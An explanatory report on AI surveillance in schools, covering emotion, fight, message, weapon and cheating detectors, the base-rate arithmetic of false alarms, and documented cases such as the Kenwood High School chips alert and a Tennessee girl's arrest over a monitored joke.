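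The study's conditions also favoured expressive faces. Some participants in early trials said they had suppressed their reactions, so Cowen and colleagues told later participants to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings. A pupil facing a detention may instead hide their feelings. Cowen also works for Hume AI, a company that develops software to measure emotional expression, so replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be useful.

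Part of the dispute comes from treating different questions as one. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, separate three questions: which expressions people produce, how accurately observers infer the feelings behind them, and how observers respond to an expression's appearance whatever the person feels. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that people in six countries matched the same faces with their own words for "anger". This is good evidence that observers share an idea of what anger looks like, but it doesn't show that the people in the pictures were angry.

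Some emotions may also be easier to recognise than others. *More than just smiling* studied 22 positive emotions and found 13 distinct facial patterns, each linked to one or two emotions. It found no specific pattern for five of the emotions, including admiration. A school therefore can't judge whether a product recognises anger from a general conclusion about emotion recognition.

Stanley (2019), in *Bogus "Aggression Detectors" Are Audio-Recording People In Public*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that there is no reason to think voices are any different from faces. That may be true, but a review of research on faces can't establish it. ProPublica's recordings are better evidence against the audio detectors because they include laughter and cheering that the software mistook for aggression.

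### Why children are harder to read

A system that works on adults may not work on children. Cowen and colleagues' participants averaged 32 years old in the English-language survey and 38 in the Japanese one. Sound Intelligence said it had calibrated its detector partly on recordings from European customers, including some of screaming children, but it didn't directly answer when ProPublica asked whether any came from schools. A company researcher had earlier helped to test a version against police reports of aggression in a Dutch pub district, but drunk adults are a poor substitute for schoolchildren in such a test.

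Pitch is one likely source of error. Young children have higher voices than adult men, and the detector tended to respond to higher-pitched voices if they were also rough or strained. The results for girls' speech suggest that a threshold that suits one group may produce more false alarms in another. The evidence comes from only a handful of voices, so it can't show how large the difference would be in a whole school.

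Autistic pupils face a further risk because some hum, shout or repeat phrases when they are excited or overwhelmed, and their faces and tone of voice may not match what other people expect. A detector could correctly pick up strain in a pupil's voice but wrongly label it aggression. A single overall accuracy figure could hide many such mistakes, because autistic children are a small minority of pupils. To find them, the vendor would have to test the product separately on autistic children, with help from people who know the children well enough to interpret their behaviour.

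Labels can also introduce racial bias. Psychologists have found that adults are more likely to misread a Black child's face as angry than a white child's. Suppose a company shows adults clips of 100 Black children and 100 white children, and 20 children in each group are angry. The adults label 30 of the Black children and 20 of the white children as angry. A model that reproduced every label would score 100% when the company tested it against those labels, even though it would wrongly label at least ten Black children as angry.

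To fix this, the company would need better evidence of what the children felt, such as their own accounts soon after the event, rather than more clips with the same kind of labels. Even these accounts would be imperfect, because young children can't always explain their feelings and a child who expects punishment has a reason to deny being angry.

### Would a more capable model solve the problem?

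The 2019 detector couldn't understand words, which explains some of its mistakes, such as triggering when pupils playing Pictionary shouted "A fireman!" Today's multimodal models can process sound, images and text together, and a good one could probably work out from the recording that the pupils were playing a game. The research on actors suggests that context also helps people interpret faces, so a model that uses context has an advantage over one that analyses each frame separately.

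A multimodal model that agrees with adults about which children look angry has learned how adults interpret children, including any bias in those interpretations. A school that wanted to use it to detect anger would need to test how often it was right about what pupils felt, including pupils whose faces and voices are unusual.

Taking context into account also reduces pupils' privacy. Vendors reassure parents that Halo doesn't record pupils, and a device that measures only noise reveals little about their private lives. But a model that can tell a joke from a threat has to process what pupils say. It could do that without storing the words, but families would have to trust that it did. Ray and Boitey describe a pupil who hacked his school's bathroom sensor and turned it into a live listening bug. Motorola has since fixed the flaw with an update.

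### Detecting a fight on video

Video fight detection software looks for an act that is already happening, such as two pupils hitting each other, and doesn't have to infer whether either of them is angry. People can check its results by watching the clip, which makes the claim that software can detect fights much easier to test, and more plausible, than the claim that it can detect emotions.

Some cases are still hard. Friends wrestle for fun, a hug can look like a grab, and a crowd may hide a real fight from the camera.

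Researchers often test fight detectors on short clips already sorted into fights and non-fights. One long-used collection, the Hockey Fight dataset, has 1,000 clips from professional ice hockey, half of them fights. A high score on it shows that software can distinguish a hockey fight from ordinary play. Detecting fights in a school corridor is harder because the software has to find the start of a fight in hours of continuous video, in changing light, among children who run and jostle all day. Fights are also far rarer there than in the test clips, so a system with an excellent benchmark score can still produce mostly false alarms.

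Audio detectors can perform far worse in the field than in an early test. The company's study of the Dutch pub district described the results as "so impressive" that several police departments considered the detector indispensable. The New Jersey hospital gave up on the detector after a three-year pilot that cost $22,000.

Before relying on a fight detector, a school could run it for several weeks with the alerts hidden from staff. Adults would review the flagged clips, a random sample of the remaining video, and every fight that staff had reported. The flagged clips would show how often the alerts were wrong, and the rest would give some idea of what the software missed. The trial should include PE lessons and the last day of term, when play is likely to look most like fighting.

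Even a detector that passed this test would show only that two pupils had hit each other, not whether one of them was defending himself.

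## How often are automated accusations wrong?

Guns, serious threats and fights are rare in schools, while harmless bags and messages number in the millions. Wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of those harmless items can produce far more false alarms than there are real cases.

### A million messages, 100 threats

Suppose software checks a million messages from pupils, and 100 of them contain a real threat. The base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is among everything the software checks, is 1 in 10,000. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of real threats that the software flags. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag. In this example, both are 99%.

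The software flags 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which adds 9,999 false flags. Staff receive 10,098 flags, of which 99 are correct, so the precision (the share of flags that are correct) is just under 1%.

For a base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, the general formula is:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c))

The term bs is the share of all messages that are correctly flagged, and (1 − b)(1 − c) is the share that are wrongly flagged. When b is tiny, false flags outnumber true ones unless c is extremely close to 100%. The table shows the results for a million messages if sensitivity stays at 99%.

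| Real threats | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add just one true flag to the first row. Flagging fewer harmless messages helps much more, and so does looking for something more common.

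In the first row, a flagged message is 99% likely to be harmless, but a principal who hears that the software is "99% accurate" may conclude that a flagged pupil is 99% likely to have made a threat. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when threats are rare, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the messages correctly.

Human reviewers can help. If they dismissed 95% of the false flags and passed on every true one, the school would receive 99 true alerts and about 500 false ones, which raises precision to 17%. But this assumes reviewers can spot the software's mistakes. A reviewer who sees only one line of a joke between friends may lack the same context the software lacked.

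### What message monitoring finds

Some of the most detailed public data on real alerts come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district bought monitoring software from the company Gaggle in 2023. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of the district's records. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms.

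The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) describes false alerts from Gaggle. Administrators questioned a pupil who had written "gonna die" about running a fitness test in Crocs. Another pupil had written "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother. Gaggle deleted a photograph of girls in tank tops from an art pupil's account after wrongly classifying it as child pornography. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

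About a third of Lawrence's alerts concerned something officials thought worth their attention. That is far better than 1%, partly because Gaggle was also looking for more common problems, such as bullying and substance abuse. But some of these alerts were minor. According to The Washington Post, staff dealt with some by reprimanding pupils for their choice of words, and reported 18 incidents to the police. Probably well under a third of all alerts concerned a serious danger.

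It's also unclear how much human review those alerts received. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, who relied on company websites, list Gaggle among the eight companies without a human review team. But Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) describes Gaggle employees checking screenshots before the company alerts a school. If that description is right, an employee had reviewed Lawrence's false alarms before Gaggle sent them.

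Lawrence has since switched to a product called ManagedMethods. The superintendent didn't respond when a reporter asked how the two products compare, according to Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

The records from Vancouver, Washington, cover more alerts but don't provide an error rate. Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents there for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Reporters who saw the flagged material found many serious cases and many false alarms, including an essay about the importance of consent. Alerts concerned nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024.

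At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the figure was about one in four. Pupils there may have more problems than pupils elsewhere, but they may also write more fiction. The principal's office called in one pupil, Bryn Foster, over a short story with a mildly violent scene. If a district used alert counts to rank its schools by danger, the ranking could instead reflect how much creative writing each school sets.

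Alert counts from different products are also hard to compare. The New Franklin district in Missouri has about 400 pupils and uses a free version of a program called Bark. The program has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is at least 500 for every pupil now enrolled, so most of the alerts can't have led to a careful investigation.

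### The evidence that alerts save lives

Schools that buy this software usually accept that it makes mistakes, but they argue that it also finds children nobody else would have noticed. Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, was sceptical until she received an alert that a pupil had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. K-12 Dive describes a similar case from a report by the research organisation RAND, in which an alert identified a pupil at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed.

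These cases are a good reason to take the software seriously, even if most of its alerts are false. But they don't show how often it saves a life, and vendors' figures on that are hard to believe.

MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* includes a summary of a survey in which users of student safety software said it had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years, or 250 per 100,000 pupils a year. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) puts the 2016 suicide rate at just over 5 per 100,000 for white American children and lower for Black children. For the survey's figure to be right, suicide would have to be about 50 times as common without the software as it was in 2016. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticises Gaggle's separate claim to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, because the company designed the metric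 itself.

The users were probably counting pupils who had thought or written about suicide, most of whom would not have died. In Missouri, 11.7% of the pupils surveyed in 2024 said they had seriously considered suicide, more than 2,000 times the annual death rate in the Axios figures. An alert can therefore correctly flag a child in distress who is not about to die, so its precision depends on whether the school is trying to detect distress or imminent suicide.

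Neosho had an average of two pupil suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon in 2020, and then had none for four years. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about 1 in 3,000, so something probably changed. But the district had also set up a community-wide mental health task force and taught pupils coping skills, and Clements doesn't give the software full credit. Neosho is also one of many districts that use Beacon, and a company will naturally publicise the ones with the best results.

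*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* avoids that problem by comparing how suicide rates changed over time in 65 counties where schools kept using Beacon and in 1,236 others. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

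This is the best evidence in the software's favour, but districts chose whether to buy Beacon, and those worried enough to buy it may also have hired counsellors or trained their teachers. The study describes its causal conclusions as limited. GoGuardian (2025) acknowledges this in its announcement but also says the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for such tools. RAND's 2023 review found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from this kind of monitoring. Alerts have probably saved some children, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

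None of this is evidence for using alerts to punish. In the cases above, the child benefited because an adult came to help.

### Weapon detection

In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported that Hempfield Area High School had turned off Wi-AI. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the objects they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns associated with concealed weapons. The system repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons.

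The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but superintendent Mark Holtzman told a local television station that the system was "not near 95%". CurvePoint, the company that makes Wi-AI, replied that Hempfield was a test site and not an operational deployment. That is fair, since *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) had described the system as a pilot that the company expected to run in 15 districts. The school still has its older walk-through detector, and the district will get its money back.

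Even 95% would have been a poor target if it meant that the system cleared 95% of unarmed pupils, because a school where 1,000 pupils arrive each day would get about 50 false alarms daily.

Guns are so rare in schools that high precision is very difficult to achieve. Dallas Observer's *Schools Across North Texas Use Weapons Detection Systems. But Do They Work?* cites a count of more than 1,150 guns that American schools seized in 2022–23 before anyone fired them, or about six per school day. With roughly 50 million pupils, that is one known gun for every eight million arrivals at school.

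Adults don't find every gun. If the true number were 100 times the number they find, a school of 1,000 pupils would see about two guns in a 180-day year. A scanner with 99% specificity would raise about 1,800 false alarms in that year, or ten every morning. Knives are presumably more common, so a scanner that also looks for them will have a better ratio of true alarms to false ones.

AI detectors do find weapons in schools. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old in March 2026 after a detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. *A new weapons detection system at Upper Darby schools found brass knuckles* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024) reports that scanners from the company Evolv found the knuckles and a knife on their first day. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina had found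 four firearms with Evolv scanners by the time Education Week (2023) wrote about it. Scanners may also persuade some pupils to leave weapons at home, which a count of alarms would not show.

Scanners also miss weapons. *Scanner Sees Guns, Misses Knives* reports that a school in Utica, New York, stopped using its Evolv scanner after a pupil got past it with a knife that was later used in an attack. Officials elsewhere had warned Charlotte-Mecklenburg that they had passed a Glock handgun through the scanners without setting them off.

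A school can reduce false alarms by making its scanners less sensitive, but Blad quotes the school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump warning that they may then miss more guns and knives. Charlotte-Mecklenburg instead told pupils to hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through, which reduces the harm from false alarms by making it easier for staff to see what set off the scanner.

Operators may also pay too little attention to alarms when so many are false, Nikita Ermolaev of IPVM, a publication that covers security equipment, told the Dallas Observer. Staff could then wave a pupil through even when a scanner has correctly detected a gun.

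Cameras that look for visible guns can make a different kind of mistake by flagging objects that are meant to look like weapons. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) describes a system from VOLT AI in which trained reviewers watch a few seconds of video before and after each flag. A Texas district that uses it has still received alerts about a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a rifle belonging to the colour guard, a marching display team. Calling the drama teacher would have helped to identify the sword, whereas a sharper picture might not have.

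### Cheating detection

Cheating is much more common than bringing a gun to school, so software that looks for it can have much better precision. When the plagiarism-software company Turnitin launched an AI-writing detector in 2023, it said the detector would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Suppose that claim is true, a school's 1,000 pupils each submit 20 essays a year, a chatbot wrote one essay in ten, and the detector catches 80% of those. It would correctly flag 1,600 essays and wrongly flag at most 180, so its precision would be about 90% or higher.

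Even a 1% false-positive rate means many wrongly accused children. If the errors fall at random, a pupil who honestly writes 20 essays in a year has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. A teacher who takes a flag to mean the pupil is 99% certain to have cheated will be badly misled.

The errors may also be more common for some groups of students. *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (Klein, 2024) describes an older experiment in which researchers ran seven widely used detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for an English-language test. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but correctly classified essays by American eighth-graders who were native speakers. If detectors flagged half of a group's honest essays, precision for that group in the example above would fall from 90% to about 15%.

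Both detectors and chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so that result can't be used as the error rate of a current product. The same is true of a vendor's claim from 2023. A useful figure would come from testing the current version of the detector on text from recent chatbots and on writing by pupils of the same age and language background as those who will face the accusations.

Exam monitoring software watches pupils through a webcam and flags possible signs of cheating, such as looking away or a second voice in the room. In 2021, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested one product, Proctorio, on 30 students and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. The experiment was very small and is now old, and the students were studying computer science, so they were probably better than most at evading the software. Still, it illustrates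 that a school can't treat the absence of a flag as evidence of honesty. Flags based on gaze are also weak evidence, because children often look away from the screen to think.

Klein also reports a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. In the survey, 20% of Black, 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. The survey covered 1,045 parents and one teenager from each family.

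The gap is worrying, but the survey can't show how much of it comes from software. Teachers usually decide which essays to check. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest essays, whoever wrote them, and a teacher checks 60 honest essays by Black pupils and 20 by white pupils. On average, the Black pupils will get three false flags and the white pupils one. This bias is called differential selection, and it can also affect office referrals.

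Some accusations also involved no software, as far as the pupils knew. Of the teenagers who said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work, 79% said someone had submitted it to a detector and 27% said nobody had. (The figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because some teenagers had been flagged more than once.) Pupils may not know what a teacher did before accusing them. Nobody checked whether the accusations were false, so some pupils may have denied using AI when they had used it.

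To measure how much the software contributes to differences between groups, researchers would need essays that they knew pupils had written unaided. They could run them all through the same detector and compare how often it wrongly flags each group's work. A second experiment could show teachers the same essays and detector scores under different pupil names, to test whether the name affects how they treat a score.

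The consequences for a pupil can be serious. *Disciplining AI Use* (Curran and Goo, 2025) examined 73 codes of conduct in Florida and found that only 17 mentioned AI. Of those, 16 specified possible penalties, from telling the parents to suspension, expulsion or legal action. The paper also cites survey results from 2023–24 in which 64% of teachers reported disciplinary cases related to generative AI, but only 28% had been trained in how to respond to suspected misuse.

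### Why the full error rates are hard to find

Lawrence's records show how often an alert turned out to be a non-issue, but not how many pupils in danger wrote something that never triggered an alert, or how many things the software checked in total. A school needs both of those missing numbers to calculate the software's sensitivity and specificity.

Counting missed cases is hard even for a vendor that wants to. In the million-message example, the software left 989,902 messages unflagged, and only one of them was a threat. If staff read a random 10,000 of those messages, they would almost certainly find no threats. Even if the software had missed 50 of the 100 threats, a sample of that size would contain only 0.5 threats on average. Staff who find no threats in the sample therefore can't tell whether the detector is excellent or misses half of all threats.

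There are cheaper methods. A school could plant realistic test messages, or carry a dummy weapon through the scanner at random times. It could also check whether the software had raised an alert before each known fight or suicide attempt. These methods would be much better than nothing, though none gives a perfect figure, because test messages may be easier to spot than real ones and adults don't learn about every incident.

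Vendors and schools also each hold only part of the information needed to calculate full error rates. A vendor can count how many messages its software scans, while the school finds out which alerts were real. Vendors have little reason to publish numbers that make their products look bad. Lurye reports that companies closely guard their false-alert rates, which the public can see only if schools track the data themselves. Officials in Owasso, Oklahoma, which received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, said they didn't track whether the software worked, though they believed it had saved lives.

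No US federal agency tracks which schools use AI weapon detection, according to Blad. The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of misrepresenting how well some of its products for schools worked. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to change its marketing. It also offered to let 65 districts end their contracts early, but only five asked to. The others may have been satisfied, or may not have wanted to explain to parents why they were removing a weapon detector.

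### How many errors are too many?

How precise flags need to be depends on what an adult does after one. Let p be the precision (the share of flags that are true), B the benefit of acting on a true flag, and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on every flag does more good than harm if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a counsellor responds to each flag with a private chat, and that reaching a suicidal pupil does 1,000 times as much good as a needless chat does harm. The chats then do more good than harm overall if more than 0.1% of flags are correct, so a detector can be worth using even if 99% of its flags are wrong.

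If the school responds with a suspension, and suspending an innocent child is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the precision has to exceed 91%. Only about a third of Lawrence's alerts were real issues, which is far below that threshold. People will disagree about the exact ratios, but it's hard to think of reasonable ones that make the same error rate acceptable for both purposes.

A response described as a welfare check can still harm a child. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state mental health law. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic. If the likely response is a forced examination, or police pointing guns at a boy with a bag of chips, C is much larger than for a chat, so the school needs much better evidence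 before it acts.

Even gentle checks take time. A counsellor who spent 15 minutes on each of the 10,098 flags in the million-message example would need more than 2,500 hours, well over a year's work. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told the Associated Press that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor.

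A school can also usually delay a penalty while it checks the evidence, but it may not be able to delay its response to a possible suicide. A teacher who receives a flag about an essay has time to look at earlier drafts and ask the pupil to explain the argument. If the pupil explains it well, that is better evidence than the detector's score.

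## What happens between an alarm and a punishment?

A false flag can have no effect on a child or lead to the child being handcuffed, depending on what adults do next. A flag can also be accurate in the narrow sense that the pupil typed the words, yet still lead to great harm because the response is disproportionate. Two American cases, one involving a camera and the other a chat message, are documented well enough to follow step by step.

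### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating chips with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home from football practice. The school's cameras sent video to Gun Detect, Omnilert software that scans for objects resembling firearms.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains who should do what after an alert. Trained safety staff at the district either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, which ends the matter. Principals receive the alerts too, but only for awareness. The district gives this timeline:

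| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

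The review took about two minutes and reached the right answer. Police arrived 17 minutes later anyway.

Accounts of the timing differ. Ray and Boitey write that the principal had already called the police when an officer found no threat. The district's timeline and the pupils' lawsuit both put the cancellation before the call. The order matters because it changes the remedy. The review was already over when the principal called, so the problem was that its result didn't reach the people who acted. Telling principals to wait for the review would have helped if the principal had called too early. Simpson (2026), in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, puts the cancellation "more than 10 minutes" before the police arrived, which is compatible with the district's 17 minutes but less exact.

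According to The Baltimore Banner, a November 2025 report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

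Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Each extra recipient is another person who can miss a cancellation, and at Kenwood one person missing it was enough. The inspector general's office recommended reviewing how many people get alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so they all see the same thing. The office couldn't verify the claim that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

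The inspector general also concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and not simply to a bag of chips. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. But it could still produce more false alerts for some groups than for others, which only a comparison of false alerts across groups would reveal. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, a question that can't be answered by examining the software.

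### What the pupils allege

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other current and former pupils sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. No court has tested their claims. The plaintiffs say that at least six police cars pulled up and that officers, some with guns drawn, ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They also say the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake and passed the alert on.

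The lawsuit blames the principal more than the inspector general did. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the pupils' lawyers, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that the alert was still active. Both accounts could be true, since the principal may have failed to check and the phone display may have made that mistake easy.

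*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. That is a fair description of the detector, but schools also rely on the messages the system sends, and the inspector general thought the design of those messages could contribute to mistakes like this one. The district and the police also defended the initial alert process, but acknowledged problems with how they handled the cancellation.

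Information was also lost as the alert was passed on. The alert began as an uncertain reading of an image, and safety staff then marked it as a mistake. By the time an officer reached the school, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which left out both the uncertainty and the cancellation. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers at the scene doubting the alert, but they had already arrived with their guns drawn. The complaint quotes one of them thanking the boys for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

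A principal who sees what looks like a gun and can't reach the safety office has a strong reason to call for help, even if that decision is easy to blame in hindsight. Ignoring a real gun could get people killed. In another lawsuit against Omnilert, a pupil injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the system was running but didn't detect the gunman's pistol. That claim is also unproven.

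### A joke in Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account, which the school monitored with Gaggle. Lurye reports that the friends had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

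Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

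Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed it wasn't a threat. She blamed technology that picks up words regardless of context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed the school, which he said hadn't used the product as intended. The product is meant to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

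Both have a point. Software that understood the conversation might not have raised the alarm. But many adults would want to know that a pupil had written this, even as a joke, and a teacher could have dealt with it by talking to her and phoning her mother. If officials had counted flags the way Lawrence, Kansas, did, they might well have recorded this one as a real issue and not a false alarm. The software's measured accuracy would then have gone up, even though its alarm had led to a child being jailed.

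Patterson's defence is also a little too convenient. Gaggle sells to schools that work under state laws and alongside police officers, so it can foresee that some schools will treat an alert about killing as a police matter. A company that wants teachable moments could, for example, send jokes and insults to a counsellor by default.

### How the law turns a flag into a police matter

Zero-tolerance rules fix the response to an offence in advance, so staff can't weigh the circumstances. Mandatory-reporting laws require staff to tell the authorities about the offence. In 2023 Tennessee passed a zero-tolerance law requiring schools to immediately tell law enforcement about any threat of mass violence against a school. If staff read "any" literally, they have no reason to ask whether a threat is credible, and "immediately" leaves them little time to find out.

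The argument for such a law is that teachers may dismiss a real threat, perhaps because they like the pupil, and that the police can find out things a teacher can't, such as whether there is a gun at home. After a shooting, people often discover that someone had noticed a warning sign and kept quiet.

Monitoring software widens the law's reach, though, even when the law itself stays the same. Without such software, a school usually learns of a threat because somebody was worried enough to report it. Software that reads every chat also finds remarks that worried nobody who saw them. The same legal duty then applies to many more children, most of whom pose no danger.

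The duty to report threats can't explain everything that happened to the girl. Her message didn't mention a school, so somebody still had to decide whether the law applied. It's unclear whether staff thought they had no choice, since the school district didn't respond to Lurye's request for comment. That duty also covers only reporting. The police chose how to respond, and a court chose the house arrest.

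A report from a person can escalate in the same way as a software flag. ProPublica describes an autistic 11-year-old in Chattanooga who overheard one pupil ask another whether he was going to shoot up the school, and answered yes on the other boy's behalf. Pupils reported him. A sheriff's deputy tracked him down within hours, even though administrators had said he could come back the next day. The charter school later agreed to pay his family $100,000 to settle a lawsuit claiming that it had wrongly reported him to the police.

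Sometimes the school has no part in the decision. Lurye describes a teenager in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours. Her teachers had no chance to review the comment first.

Who receives an alert also affects the response. In Polk County, Gaggle alerts went to the district's school safety programme and led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, roughly one for every seven alerts, according to figures officers gave at public board meetings. Some of those children may well have needed urgent care, but a counsellor who received the same alerts would probably have started with a conversation more often.

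### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in simulated flying, medicine and similar work. They have repeatedly found that some people who would have judged a case correctly on their own get it wrong after seeing bad advice from a computer.

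How often reviewers confirm false alerts varies greatly with the task, so an error rate for doctors reading scans would be a poor guide to how a tired deputy head handles alerts. A school can measure its own rate by adding some alerts it knows to be false to those the system raises, then counting how many of the false ones its reviewers confirm.

A reviewer improves on the software only by confirming real threats at a higher rate than false alarms. Suppose the software flags 100 messages, of which 10 are real threats. A careful reviewer confirms 9 of the real threats and 9 of the 90 false alarms, so half of the confirmed flags are right. A hurried reviewer who confirms 90% of everything passes on 9 real threats and 81 false alarms, so only 10% of the confirmed flags are right, the same share as before the review.

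In general, if t is the share of true flags that a reviewer confirms and f is the share of false flags, then:

odds that a confirmed flag is true = odds before review × t / f

The careful reviewer has a t/f of 9, and the hurried one has a t/f of 1. Adding a second reviewer who is just as careful as the first, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would raise the precision from 50% to 90%. But if the second reviewer confirms the flag only because a colleague did, the precision stays at 50%, even though the form now has two signatures.

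Agreement between official bodies can be misleading for the same reason. In Cobb County, Georgia, a school board expelled an eighth-grader for the rest of the 2024–25 school year for using a district computer to send a message about a school shooting, and the state board upheld the decision. A judge then threw out the expulsion, as Axios' *Judge tosses expulsion of student who warned friends about shooting threat* (2025) reports. The district said hoax threats take up a great deal of time and money and lead more pupils to stay at home. The news came out in November 2025, after that school year had ended.

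### When human review corrects errors

Reviewers sometimes overrule the software. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged, Matthews reports, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls. The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, but some involved replica weapons or objects that needed a closer look.

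The district's reviewers had the advantage of seeing the image, which is usually enough to judge whether an object is a gun. They were also trained for the task and had probably seen enough alerts to know that most were harmless. Cancelling an alert was a normal part of their job. A principal who receives an occasional text about a gun has much less practice and may be afraid to do nothing.

Anyone reviewing a flagged message needs to see the conversation around it. What the girl in Tennessee wrote about Thursday would be good reason to worry on its own, but a reviewer who had read the teasing before it would probably see a bad joke.

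Hiding the software's score at first should also help. A reviewer who knows that the software put the chance of a gun at 90% may look for one in the picture and mistake a blurry hand for it. If reviewers have to record what they see before the score appears, their judgment is at least partly their own. This adds a few seconds, which is usually acceptable even for an urgent alert.

Reviewers' incentives are harder to fix. A reviewer who dismisses a real threat may face an inquiry and a lifetime of regret, while one who passes on a false alarm can say they followed procedure. Confirming every flag is therefore the safe choice for the reviewer, even if it is bad for the pupils. A district could counter this by examining needless police calls as seriously as missed threats, and by backing staff who dismissed a flag for good reasons. A law that requires staff to report every threat strengthens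 the incentive to confirm flags. If the only permitted response is to call the police, even a reviewer who reads and understands the whole conversation can't help the child.

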